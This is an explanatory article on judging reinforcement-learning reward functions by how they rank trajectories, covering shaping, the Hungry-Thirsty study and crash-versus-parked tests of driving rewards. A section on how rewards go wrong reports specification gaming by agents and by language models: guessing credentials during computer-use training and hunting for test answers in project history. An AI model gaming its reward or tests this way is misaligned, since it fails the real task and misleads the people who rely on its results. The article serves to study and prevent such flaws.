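# Judging a Reward Function by the Trajectories It Prefers

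## Rewards, returns and the orderings they imply

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and the rule that sets it is called the reward function. In most applications a person writes this rule by hand. The agent has no other information about what its designer wants, so a mistake in the rule carries over into the agent's behaviour, however good the learning algorithm is.

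One way to look for such mistakes is to check whether the reward function ranks whole trajectories as the designer would. People are bad at giving behaviour consistent numerical scores, but Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that people often find it easy to say which of two trajectories is better.

### A small task with a door

*How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox's lecture for newcomers, uses a gridworld, a board on which the agent moves one cell at a time. Every move earns a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, where the run ends. The designer wants the agent to get there in the shortest average time.

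Suppose the board has two rows and three columns, with the start at the lower left and the goal at the lower right. A door separates the lower middle cell from the goal, and in half of all runs it is locked. The agent can find out only by pushing it. The agent can also reach the goal by going up, along the top row and down. A wall separates the middle cell from the top row, so an agent that finds the door locked has to walk back to the start before taking the top route.

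The state is the agent's situation at a given moment, which here means the cell it stands in and whether it has already found the door locked. An action is a move in one of the four directions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and three of them matter here. Going straight through an open door takes two moves, going round takes four, and walking to a locked door, pushing it, walking back and going round takes seven. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks its actions, such as "always go round" or "try the door first".

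The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 1, every move counts in full, so the return on this board is minus the number of moves. With γ = 0.9, the second move adds −0.9 to the return, the third adds −0.81, and so on. Economists call the return utility, and control engineers minimise a cost, which is the return with its sign reversed.

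The same policy can produce different trajectories, because the door may or may not be locked. It therefore determines a trajectory distribution, which gives each possible trajectory a probability. The policy's score is its expected return, the average return over that distribution.

| Behaviour | Moves | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the open door | 2 | −2.00 | −1.90 | −1.80 |
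| Round by the top row | 4 | −4.00 | −3.44 | −2.95 |
| Locked door, then round | 7 | −7.00 | −5.22 | −3.95 |
| Policy "try the door first" | 2 or 7, equally likely | −4.50 | −3.56 | −2.88 |

### From returns to an ordering

A reward function and a discount factor together rank all trajectories from a common start by return, highest first. They also rank trajectory distributions by expected return. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) state both rules formally in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, treating a single trajectory as a distribution with only one possible outcome. This ranking is the induced ordering, and computing it from the reward function and discount factor requires no training.

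The discount factor can change the order of policies without changing the order of single trajectories. All three columns of the table rank the single trajectories shortest first. But going round beats trying the door with γ = 1 or γ = 0.9, while trying the door wins with γ = 0.8, because the extra moves of an unlucky run come late and hardly count any more. The designer wanted the shortest average time, which is 4 moves for going round and 4.5 for the door, so the last column ranks the policies wrongly, even though the reward function looks reasonable. Knox and colleagues found that nearly all the driving papers they reviewed discounted future reward as an aid to learning, although the usual view is that the problem itself should have no discount if the task ends.

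The example also shows that a ranking of single trajectories can leave out information needed for choices under uncertainty. The ranking places two moves above four and four above seven, but does not show by how much. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) examines what various kinds of data reveal about a reward function, assuming an unlimited supply of each. When the environment is random, comparisons between distributions of trajectories are enough to find the best policy, but error-free comparisons of single trajectories are among the few kinds of data that are not.

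The reverse question is whether every set of preferences can be expressed as a reward function. It matters here because a designer's wishes might not be expressible that way. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) answers the question exactly for preferences over distributions of finite histories. Four conditions come from classical utility theory. The preferences must compare every pair of options, must not be circular, and must not change when both options are mixed in the same proportion with a third. When one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble between those two must also be exactly as good as the middle one.

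Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition about time. Putting the same first step before two different futures may shrink the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends on that step, but may not change the preference in any other way. Preferences that meet all five conditions can be represented by a reward for each step and a discount factor, although the discount factor may have to vary with the kind of step. Preferences that break any of the conditions cannot be represented exactly this way. For example, someone who cannot say whether a little more justice is worth a little less mercy does not meet the first condition.

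### Same best policy, same ordering, same numbers

A reward function can "match" a designer's intention in at least three senses. In the weakest, the best policy under the reward function is also the best by the designer's standards. A stronger sense requires the whole ordering it induces to agree with the designer's, including the ranking of mediocre and bad behaviour. The strongest requires its values to equal those of the true reward, the reward function that would express the intention exactly. Each sense implies the weaker ones but is not implied by them.

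*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of the gap between the first two. An agent can go to one of three states, and the user likes A best, then B, then C. Say the states are worth 10, 5 and 0 to the user, but a faulty reward function assigns them 10, 0 and 5. The agent goes to A under either function, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. If A becomes unreachable, the agent with the faulty reward goes to C, the state the user likes least.

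Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in every environment with more than one state or more than two actions, some reward functions have the same best policies but order the other policies differently. The order of those other policies matters even if the environment never changes. Skalse and colleagues observe that practical learning algorithms often stop short of the best policy, so it is prudent to get the whole ordering right. An agent that learns while deployed also spends much of its time following policies from the middle of the ordering.

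Requiring two reward functions to give equal numbers is too strict. If the agent on the board receives a penalty of 100 per move instead of 1, every return is multiplied by 100 but the ordering stays the same. Nearly equal numbers also don't guarantee the same ordering. Rewards of −0.001 and +0.001 per move are almost equal, yet the first favours short runs and the second favours long ones, so under the second the agent would do best never to arrive. Skalse and Abate make the general point that two reward functions can be arbitrarily far apart and order all policies identically, or arbitrarily close and order them in reverse.

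There is a less obvious way to change the numbers and keep the ordering. Designers often add hints to a reward in order to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping, and most hints change the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind that does not. Potential-based shaping starts from a potential Φ (phi), any function that gives each state a number, such as a rough guess at how promising the state is. Each step then earns the old reward plus the discounted potential of the state it leads to, minus the potential of the state it leaves:

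R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the step, a is the action and s′ is the state after it. On the board, with γ = 1, let the potential be minus the number of moves still needed if the door stays shut: −4 at the start, −5 in front of the door, −3, −2 and −1 along the top, and 0 at the goal. Each move on the way round now earns 0 instead of −1, because it raises the potential by 1. Walking up to the door earns −2, and passing through it earns +4. The returns of the three trajectories change from −2, −4 and −7 to 2, 0 and −3. Each return rises by 4, which is minus the potential at the start, so the ordering stays the same.

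This holds under two conditions. First, the trajectories must share a starting point, or a distribution of starting points, because otherwise the added amount differs between them. The proof is given with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a score that relies on it. Second, in tasks that end, the potential must be zero wherever a run can end, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the task, any other added reward can change which policy is best in some environment.

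Requiring two reward functions to order policies the same way is less demanding than requiring them to order trajectories the same way. Suppose the reward function gives −11 when the door opens at the first push and +9 when it proves to be locked, instead of −1 either way. The average is still −1, so "try the door first" still has an expected return of −4.5 and every policy keeps its place. But the order of the individual runs is reversed, because the lucky run of two moves now has a return of −12 and the unlucky run of seven has a return of 3. A person asked to compare those two runs would reject this reward function at once, although on this board it would never lead the agent to a worse choice.

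That rejection would be a false alarm only as long as the probability that the door is locked stays the same. If the door is locked nine times in ten, the altered reward gives "try the door first" an expected return of 1.5, far above the −4 for going round, whereas the original reward gives trying the door −6.5. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result: rewards that differ only in this way can give arbitrarily different evaluations of any action whose outcomes have different probabilities in a new environment. Comparing trajectories is therefore the stricter test, and it is useful because it detects differences that could matter when those probabilities change.

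### Training an agent, or comparing orderings

The usual way to judge a reward function is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method, where a rollout is a run of the trained policy. It shows actual behaviour, but it requires a training run for each candidate and can mislead. An agent may behave badly because the learning algorithm failed to optimise a good reward function, and the faults of a bad one may not show in the environment at hand, as with the states A, B and C. Studies of hand-written rewards have also documented dangers in repeatedly adjusting a reward function in response to what trained agents do.

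A reward function can also be judged by comparing orderings directly. A person ranks a set of trajectories, or of distributions over trajectories, and this ranking is compared with the one the reward function gives. Muslimani and colleagues call the extent of agreement reward alignment. This method requires no training, and its result does not depend on which learning algorithm is used later. However, people have to spend time producing the ranking, and the result covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to include.

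If the true reward were available, one could compute its ordering of trajectories without human judgement. Gleave and colleagues say that this is rarely possible outside benchmarks. In practice, human judgement has to stand in for the true reward, so it matters whose judgement is used.

The preferences a reward function should capture often belong to someone other than the person who writes it. Muslimani and colleagues describe the typical arrangement as a collaboration between a domain expert, who can tell good performance from bad but usually cannot express this as a reward function, and a reinforcement-learning practitioner, who can write the function but may know little about the task. For a self-driving car, even more people's preferences matter. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among those with a stake in how it drives,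 and expect the weight of each to vary by region and by vehicle. All these people can dispute a ranking of trajectories without reading a formula, though somebody still has to decide how to combine their answers when they disagree.

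## How hand-written rewards go wrong

A reward function can look sensible and still rank a bad trajectory above a good one. An agent that learns well will then find the bad trajectory, gaining a high return while failing at what the designer wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

### From a racing boat to guessed credentials

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players score points by hitting targets along the route, and the game gives no points for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would still reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in a circle, timing its laps to hit each target as it came back. Although the boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong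 way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes the circling to bad reward shaping. The points served as hints on the way to the finish, but they were not potential-based. Without a discount, potential-based hints add up to zero over a loop back to the same state, whereas every lap of the lagoon earned more points.

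The same article describes a robot arm that had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, which is raised when the block rests on another. The agent turned the red block over, which also raises the bottom face and is easier than stacking. A fuller rule would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions, and that a strong learning algorithm may exploit an omission that a weaker one never finds.

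Comparing two trajectories would expose either fault without training an agent. Anyone would prefer a finished race to a long series of laps around a lagoon, but the laps score higher in the game. However, somebody has to think of the laps before they can be compared with anything, and OpenAI did not expect them.

Companies now also train language models with reinforcement learning, and the rewards go wrong in similar ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, reports that when the model was trained to operate a computer, some tasks inadvertently rewarded it for guessing credentials. Related reward hacking then appeared in computer tasks that Anthropic had kept out of training. Anthropic audited all its computer-use tasks and removed the faulty ones from later training runs. The problem arose even though, by Anthropic's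 measurements, the model cheats successfully in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model.

In programming tasks, the reward usually depends on whether the model's code passes a set of tests. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave current models programming problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model tried to get hold of the answers anyway, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. Gui believes the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. The attempts fit that explanation but don't show where the habit came from.

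### The Hungry-Thirsty task

We can't tell from individual cases how often competent designers make such mistakes. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied this in Hungry-Thirsty, a gridworld small enough for a computer to work out the best policy for any reward function.

Food lies in one corner of the grid and water in another, and walls block some moves. Each run lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent either moves one cell, eats, or drinks. The agent is hungry unless it ate in the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it is not thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, so the agent should eat as often as it can.

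The reward at each step depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty. A designer therefore has to choose just four numbers, which Booth and colleagues write as a list [a, b, c, d]:

- a when the agent is hungry and thirsty
- b when it is hungry but not thirsty
- c when it is thirsty but not hungry
- d when it is neither

The true reward is [0, 0, 1, 1], or one point per meal. Other lists can order all trajectories in the same way. Suppose a reward function gives a number h in every hungry step and a larger number f in every other step. If G is the true return of a run, its return under this reward function is

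G′ = (f − h)G + h(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁹⁹)

All runs last 200 steps, so the last term is the same for every run. [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] and [−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1] therefore both produce exactly the true ordering.

Designers are tempted to depart from the true reward because agents can be slow to learn from it. The agent gets no reward until it eats, and to eat it must first drink and cross the grid. Rewarding the agent for not being thirsty, or penalising it for being hungry, helps many algorithms learn the task faster.

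### Rewards that suit only one way of learning

A designer who tests reward functions on a single algorithm may choose one that works well only with that algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data closely but does badly on new data. They define a learning context as an algorithm, its settings and an environment. A reward function is overfit to one context if some other reward function gives worse results in that context but better results across a wider range of contexts. They always measure results by the true metric, the number of meals.

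In their first experiment, they chose each of the four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1, and left out combinations that clearly favour staying at the water. This gave 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the expected return of every action in every state. They ranked the reward functions by how many meals the agents ate during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again.

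Kendall's tau-b measures how well two such rankings agree. If there are no ties, it is the share of pairs the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0.

| What changed | Reward functions | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
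| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Learning algorithm, six pairings | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

A tau-b of 0.12 means that the two rankings agree on about 56 pairs in 100, while unrelated rankings would agree on about 50. A reward function's performance with one discount factor is therefore almost useless for predicting its performance with another.

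Changing the discount factor also changes the induced ordering, so some of this disagreement has nothing to do with learning. With the reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1.0, 0.5], agents ate about 50 meals per run when γ was 0.99 and about 5 when it was 0.5. A hungry agent loses 0.05 less per step if it is also thirsty, so drinking lowers its reward until it reaches the food. On a 6×6 grid, the food is at least five steps from the water. With γ = 0.5, a meal five steps away counts for only 3% of its value, so the agent does best to stay thirsty.

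The learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates, is a cleaner test because it has no effect on the induced ordering. Yet tau-b was only 0.11. Chance may explain part of this low value, since each rank is based on only ten agents and random variation pulls a correlation towards zero. But chance does not explain all of it, because large differences remained when Booth and colleagues trained 1,000 more agents on each of the reward functions with the largest differences.

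Their appendix also compares two reward functions, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] and [−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1], which both induce the true ordering, as the formula above shows. With γ = 0.99, agents trained on the first ate an average of 49 meals per run during training, and agents trained on the second ate 9. A designer who judged the second by its agents would probably reject it, although it expresses the task perfectly. Comparing trajectories would have shown that its ordering is correct, but not that this algorithm learns badly from it.

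Booth and colleagues compared Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms, A2C, DDQN and PPO. They used only 107 reward functions because training an agent with a neural network takes several minutes. All 107 came from participants in the human study and were correct in the easiest layouts. Only PPO and A2C produced noticeably similar rankings of the reward functions, with a tau-b of 0.25, and the true reward function ranked first for both. In the most striking case, agents trained with [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] averaged 46 meals per run under DDQN and almost none under A2C. When the test was repeated with 30 agents for each algorithm, the gap narrowed to 28 meals against 3.

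Booth and colleagues recommend that practitioners define the reward function twice, once to state the problem and once to help a particular algorithm learn. This would make comparisons between algorithms fairer. But the agent pursues whatever reward it trains on, so a designer also needs to check how the second version ranks trajectories.

### Thirty people and four numbers

In the human study, 30 people from four American research universities tried to solve the task. Each had worked on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed an in-depth course on it. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates. In a one-hour session, each participant chose the four numbers, an algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents and submitted the best combination. Participants thought aloud while an experimenter took notes. The designers of the ten best agents could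 earn a $10 bonus.

The program chose where to put the food and water for each new agent, so a good reward function had to work in all 12 possible layouts. Booth and colleagues tested the submissions with value iteration, which computes a nearly optimal policy directly from the rules of the task, so poor results could not be blamed on a failure to learn. A reward function passed in a layout if an agent following its best policy ate as many meals as an agent following the best policy under the true reward.

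When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions passed. Only 14 passed when the food and water were as far apart as possible, so the other 16 (53%) failed to express the task in at least one layout. The first 12 participants worked on a 6×6 grid, where only 4 passed the harder test. Booth and colleagues saw them struggling and gave the remaining 18 a 4×4 grid, where 10 passed. The test was lenient because it covered only the best policy, not how a reward function ranked the others.

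Many participants also abandoned a reward function that was better than the one they submitted. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried more than one reward function and whose final choice passed in the easiest layouts. For 15 of them (68%), an earlier attempt beat the final one by more than four meals per run under at least one of three standard algorithms. DDQN agents averaged 28 meals per run with a reward function that one participant abandoned, and 0.2 with the one that participant submitted.

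The figure of 68% depends on a generous definition of overfitting. Participants tried about four reward functions each, so with three algorithms, an earlier attempt had many chances to beat the final one on at least one algorithm. When an alternative measure in the appendix averages the results over all three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) overfitted. The participants didn't need to take this risk, because every algorithm on offer could learn from the true reward, but 97% of them shaped their rewards anyway.

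These percentages come from one small gridworld and one-hour sessions. Professionals with weeks to work might make fewer mistakes, but a task that takes more than four numbers to describe leaves room for many more. Booth and colleagues list the single domain as a limitation and add that their method needs a known true metric, which many real tasks lack. Later trials of trajectory comparison also used Hungry-Thirsty, so they are partly limited in the same way.

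### Judging states one at a time

The participants' remarks suggest why so many reward functions failed. Most participants (83%) chose the numbers by asking how good it is to be in each state. Participant 25, for example, reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and more important to avoid thirst than hunger. This participant chose the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. The numbers are consistent with that reasoning, but Booth and colleagues found that the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

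A rough calculation of the average reward per step shows why. Suppose that the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the 4×4 grid, and leave out the discount. An agent that keeps drinking stays hungry but not thirsty, and earns 0.3 per step. An agent that reaches the food can eat for ten steps on average before thirst sets in, and the tenth meal leaves it thirsty. If it meets no thirst on the way out, a round trip goes as follows:

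| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eat, neither hungry nor thirsty | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Eat once more and become thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | 0.09 on average | 2.65 |
| Drinking for 29 steps instead | 29 | 0.3 | 8.7 |

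Compared with drinking, a normal meal earns the agent 0.7 more and each step of the thirsty walk back earns it 1.3 less, so ten meals do not make up for nine such steps. The table also assumes that the agent completes the nine steps to the food without becoming thirsty, which happens only 39% of the time. Otherwise it has to turn back without eating. With these failed trips included, commuting earns about −0.08 per step.

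The result depends on the distance. If the food is only three steps away, the same calculation gives nearly equal rewards per step, 0.32 for commuting and 0.30 for drinking. The effect of distance is clearer under participant 23's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. Drinking earns 0.5 per step, while commuting earns about 0.62 if the food is three steps away and 0.39 if it is nine. This agrees with the test by Booth and colleagues, in which the reward passed with the food and water in adjacent corners and failed with them in opposite corners. A designer who trained agents only in the easy layouts would not have noticed the problem.

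About 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards add up over time. One of them, Participant 23, warned that an agent rewarded for being hungry but not thirsty would collect that reward at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the reward above gives 0.5 for that state. So a designer can understand the principle and still get the sum wrong, since it depends on distances and on the chance of becoming thirsty. Booth and colleagues note that Knox and Stone reported similar short-sightedness in 2015 among non-experts who trained agents by giving feedback.

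Rating states one at a time leaves out how long the agent will spend in each state and which bad states it must pass through to reach a good one, while a trajectory includes both. Over 200 steps with the food nine steps away, commuting yields about 45 meals and drinking yields none, so participant 25 would surely have preferred the commuting run. But the reward function gives that run a return of about −17 and the drinking run a return of 60. Adding up the rewards for these two runs would have exposed the mistake before any agent was trained.

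Few practitioners check their reward functions this way. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 people who had designed a reward function in the past year, and 22 of them had refined it by trial and error. Eighteen judged their reward functions by watching agents that had finished training, and only two scored example trajectories. Knox and colleagues found that the designers in all the driving research they reviewed had also used trial and error.

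## Testing a reward on two or three trajectories

Knox calls a reward function perfectly aligned if it orders all distributions over outcomes as the human stakeholder does. On this definition alignment is a yes-or-no property, and a single pair in the wrong order is enough to make the answer no. Knox and colleagues use the following condition as a test:

A ≺ B exactly when G(A) < G(B)

Here ≺ means "is less preferred than" and G is the return. The tester picks two trajectories that almost everyone would rank the same way, which avoids arguments about whose preferences count, and calculates both returns by hand. If the returns come out in the wrong order, the reward function has a flaw, but the right order doesn't rule out flaws that other pairs would reveal.

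Finding that a reward function ranks two trajectories in the wrong order doesn't show how serious the flaw is, since swapping two nearly equal drives might never matter. Knox and colleagues say that a strong preference for one of the two trajectories does imply a severe flaw. Knox knows of no more powerful method for finding misalignment than this comparison.

### A crash or a parked car

Knox and colleagues applied the test to reward functions from research on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning. They surveyed 19 publications and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the researchers for the missing details. Collisions appeared to be impossible in one of the ten tasks, which left nine reward functions to test.

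In one trajectory, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Knox and colleagues presume that any reasonable group of stakeholders would rather leave the car parked, but seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher return. They did not calculate returns for the nine publications outside the close study, though they judged that a similar proportion would fail.

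The table shows five of the nine reward functions. The first three fail the test and the last two pass it.

| Driving task | Penalty for crashing | Return: crash halfway | Return: parked | Return: trip completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town routes in the CARLA simulator | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town routes with a motion planner | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
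| Turn at an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | about 2,300 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The CARLA reward function gives 1 point per metre of progress. It subtracts 0.00002 for a total wreck and 2 for leaving the lane, so any crash more than about two metres from the start has a higher return than staying parked. Even if the damage penalty were a million times larger, a crash at 500 metres would still have a higher return than staying parked.

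The size of a penalty means little on its own. The roundabout and intersection rewards both subtract 10 for a crash. But the roundabout reward gives about 5 points for every tenth of a second of driving, so a fifth of a second makes up for the crash. At the intersection, the only positive reward is 1 point for getting across. In a smaller example from Knox, four steps of progress earn 1 point each and the crash subtracts 1, so the return is 3, compared with 0 for staying parked. Each of these numbers looks sensible, and the mistake appears only in the sum, as in the Hungry-Thirsty task.

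The returns are estimates because Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and distances, usually a trip length of 1 km when they did not know the real one. They also left out discounting, but the seven failing reward functions would still fail with it, because the crash comes at the end of the drive, where discounting shrinks the penalty most. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second, a penalty 30 seconds into the drive counts for only 5% of its value.

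### How much risk a reward allows

The two reward functions that pass the test also correctly rank a completed trip above a parked car. But a real car has to choose between staying parked and starting a drive that could end in a crash or an arrival, rather than between a certain crash and a certain arrival. As with the locked door, that choice depends on how far apart the returns are.

The condition about gambles described earlier, known in utility theory as the continuity axiom, helps to measure these gaps. If outcome B ranks between A and C, the indifference point is the probability p of getting C at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. The returns determine it:

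G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

p = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A))

Multiplying all three returns by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves p unchanged. Rescaling and potential-based shaping therefore can't hide how much risk a reward function allows.

Muslimani and colleagues take a driving example from Knox and MacGlashan (2024). A completed trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The order is right, so the reward function passes the test on single trajectories. But its indifference point is a 5/6 chance of completing the trip, so an agent that maximises this reward would set out whenever it expected to crash on fewer than one trip in six. If it crashed on one trip in ten, a risk few people would accept, its expected return would be 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked.

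Knox and colleagues convert the indifference point into a distance that they can compare with human driving. For every crash there are p/(1 − p) completed trips, and the crash itself ends a trip halfway:

distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

In the example, this is 5.5 trip lengths per crash, or 55 km if each trip is 10 km long. For the intersection reward, p is 0.835 and the trip is a turn of about 20 metres, which gives 0.11 km per crash. For the crowd reward, p is 0.962 and the trip is 40 metres, which gives 1.02 km. (The appendix by Knox and colleagues lists a crash return of −515.71 for the crowd reward, but their indifference point matches −2,342, the return calculated with the full penalty.) The other seven reward functions have no such threshold, because an agent maximising any of them would drive even if it were certain to crash halfway.

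For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the distance per police-reported crash for several groups of American drivers. For drunk 16- to 17-year-olds, they multiplied the crash rate of all drivers that age by 37, an estimate of the added risk from alcohol. Even under the crowd reward, the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car would be acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often per kilometre as these teenagers, which puts the teenagers at roughly 2,000 km per crash. To require that distance on 10 km trips, the example above would need a crash return of about −2,000 instead of −50.

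Knox and colleagues offer the human figures only as very rough bounds on what American society tolerates, since the law lets 16-year-olds drive but bans drunk driving. They also note that one of the seven reward functions that favoured the crash was written for a racing video game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it. Distance is an awkward measure for the intersection task, because a turn is more dangerous than the same length of open road. But the result is not much better when measured per turn, since the reward allows a crash on one turn in six.

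The result also depends on details outside the reward function, such as the time limit. At the intersection, a parked car loses 0.01 points per step until time runs out at 20 seconds. When something blocked the view, the researchers allowed 60 seconds. If everything else stays the same, the longer limit lowers the return for staying parked from −1 to −3, which lowers the indifference point to 0.65. The same reward function then prefers turning even if about one turn in three ends in a crash.

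The method works for other tasks if the tester can find an option with a certain outcome, often doing nothing, and a gamble that can turn out better or worse than that. It can also expose a fault where nothing dangerous happens. Suppose a reward function rewards a car in proportion to its progress towards the destination. A taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway then scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would prefer the service that cancels, and most passengers probably would too.

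One objection is that a large crash penalty can stop an agent from learning to drive at all. An untrained agent crashes often, so it may correctly learn that its current policy is worse than staying parked, and then never gain the experience it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the agent can start from a reasonably good policy, or that designers can use a separate shaping reward that softens the penalty at first and raises it to its true value as the agent improves. They argue against softening the penalty in the reward function itself, because the true reward describes the task and should not depend on how well the agent currently drives. A lenient penalty would also be too small to discourage the remaining crashes of an agent that has improved. This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues leave it to later work to show that agents can learn to drive this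 way.

The learning algorithm may also shrink a large penalty before the agent trains on it. Knox warns that some algorithms clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Suppose a designer sets −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the goal, and the algorithm clips every reward to between −1 and 1. The agent then trains on −1 for a collision and +1 for the goal. If staying parked earns 0, its indifference point is a crash probability of 1/2, so it would prefer driving to staying parked even if it crashed on nearly half its trips.

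### Hints and loopholes

Comparing pairs and comparing indifference points are two of the eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues propose. Four others check only for warning signs: the reward function leaves out an outcome that matters, such as passenger comfort; it counts one outcome twice; the designer tuned it by trial and error; or the published description of the task is incomplete.

Unsafe shaping is a more definite fault. To find it, the tester looks for rewards that guide behaviour instead of measuring what it achieves, then checks whether the designer used a method known to be safe, such as potential-based shaping, or has a convincing argument that the shaping does no harm. Of the 19 driving publications, 13 clearly used shaping, such as rewarding cars for overtaking or keeping their distance from other vehicles, or penalising them for changing lanes or straying from the centre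 of the lane. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward.

It is often easy to think of a situation where such a hint is harmful. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. A charge for fuel could also discourage a driver from accelerating out of danger, but fuel is a real cost. If the weights are right, trading some fuel for safety improves the overall result. But nobody benefits from lane-keeping itself, so an agent that gives up safety for lane-keeping points makes the overall result worse.

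Knox recommends writing an aligned reward function first and keeping any shaping in a separate function. The designer can then plot the return from each function during training and see whether the agent is earning more shaping reward while doing worse at the task.

A loophole is a fault that becomes apparent when a trained agent exploits it. In one of Knox's gridworlds, the agent earns 1 point for every move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. An agent that steps back and forth beside the goal therefore earns a point on every second move for as long as it keeps doing so. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a trajectory with the unwanted behaviour and removing that behaviour with as few changes as possible. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole. In the gridworld, removing ten of the back-and-forth detours lowers the return by 10 points, although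 the agent reaches the goal sooner.

This check produces a pair for the preference test without anyone having to imagine the bad behaviour in advance, but it requires a trained agent. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. They suspect the designers had already removed any during trial and error.

### A driving test for agents

A few trajectories can prove that a reward function is flawed. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) show in *Value Alignment Verification* that a few can also prove an agent aligned, if the tester can assume enough about it. They look for the smallest set of questions that separates aligned agents from misaligned ones, and compare it to a driving test. They count an agent as aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function or, in an approximate version, if its return from any state is within a fixed amount of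 the optimal return. This is agreement on the best policy, the weakest kind of match described earlier.

Their main proof relies on two assumptions. The agent must act optimally for some reward function of its own, and both this function and the human's must be weighted sums of the same known features. The return of a trajectory is then a weighted sum too. If Φ(A) and Φ(B) list the discounted total of each feature along trajectories A and B, and w lists the agent's weights, an agent that ranks B above A must have weights that satisfy

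w · (Φ(B) − Φ(A)) > 0

The car example shows how such answers narrow down the weights. Say a completed trip is worth s, a crash is worth c and staying parked is worth 0. Preferring a completed trip to staying parked requires s > 0. Preferring to stay parked over taking a trip with a 10% chance of crashing requires 0.9s + 0.1c < 0, so the penalty for a crash must be more than nine times the reward for a trip. Weights of s = 10 and c = −50 satisfy the first condition but not the second. On a graph with s on one axis and c on the other, each answer corresponds to a line through the origin and rules out all the weights on one side of it.

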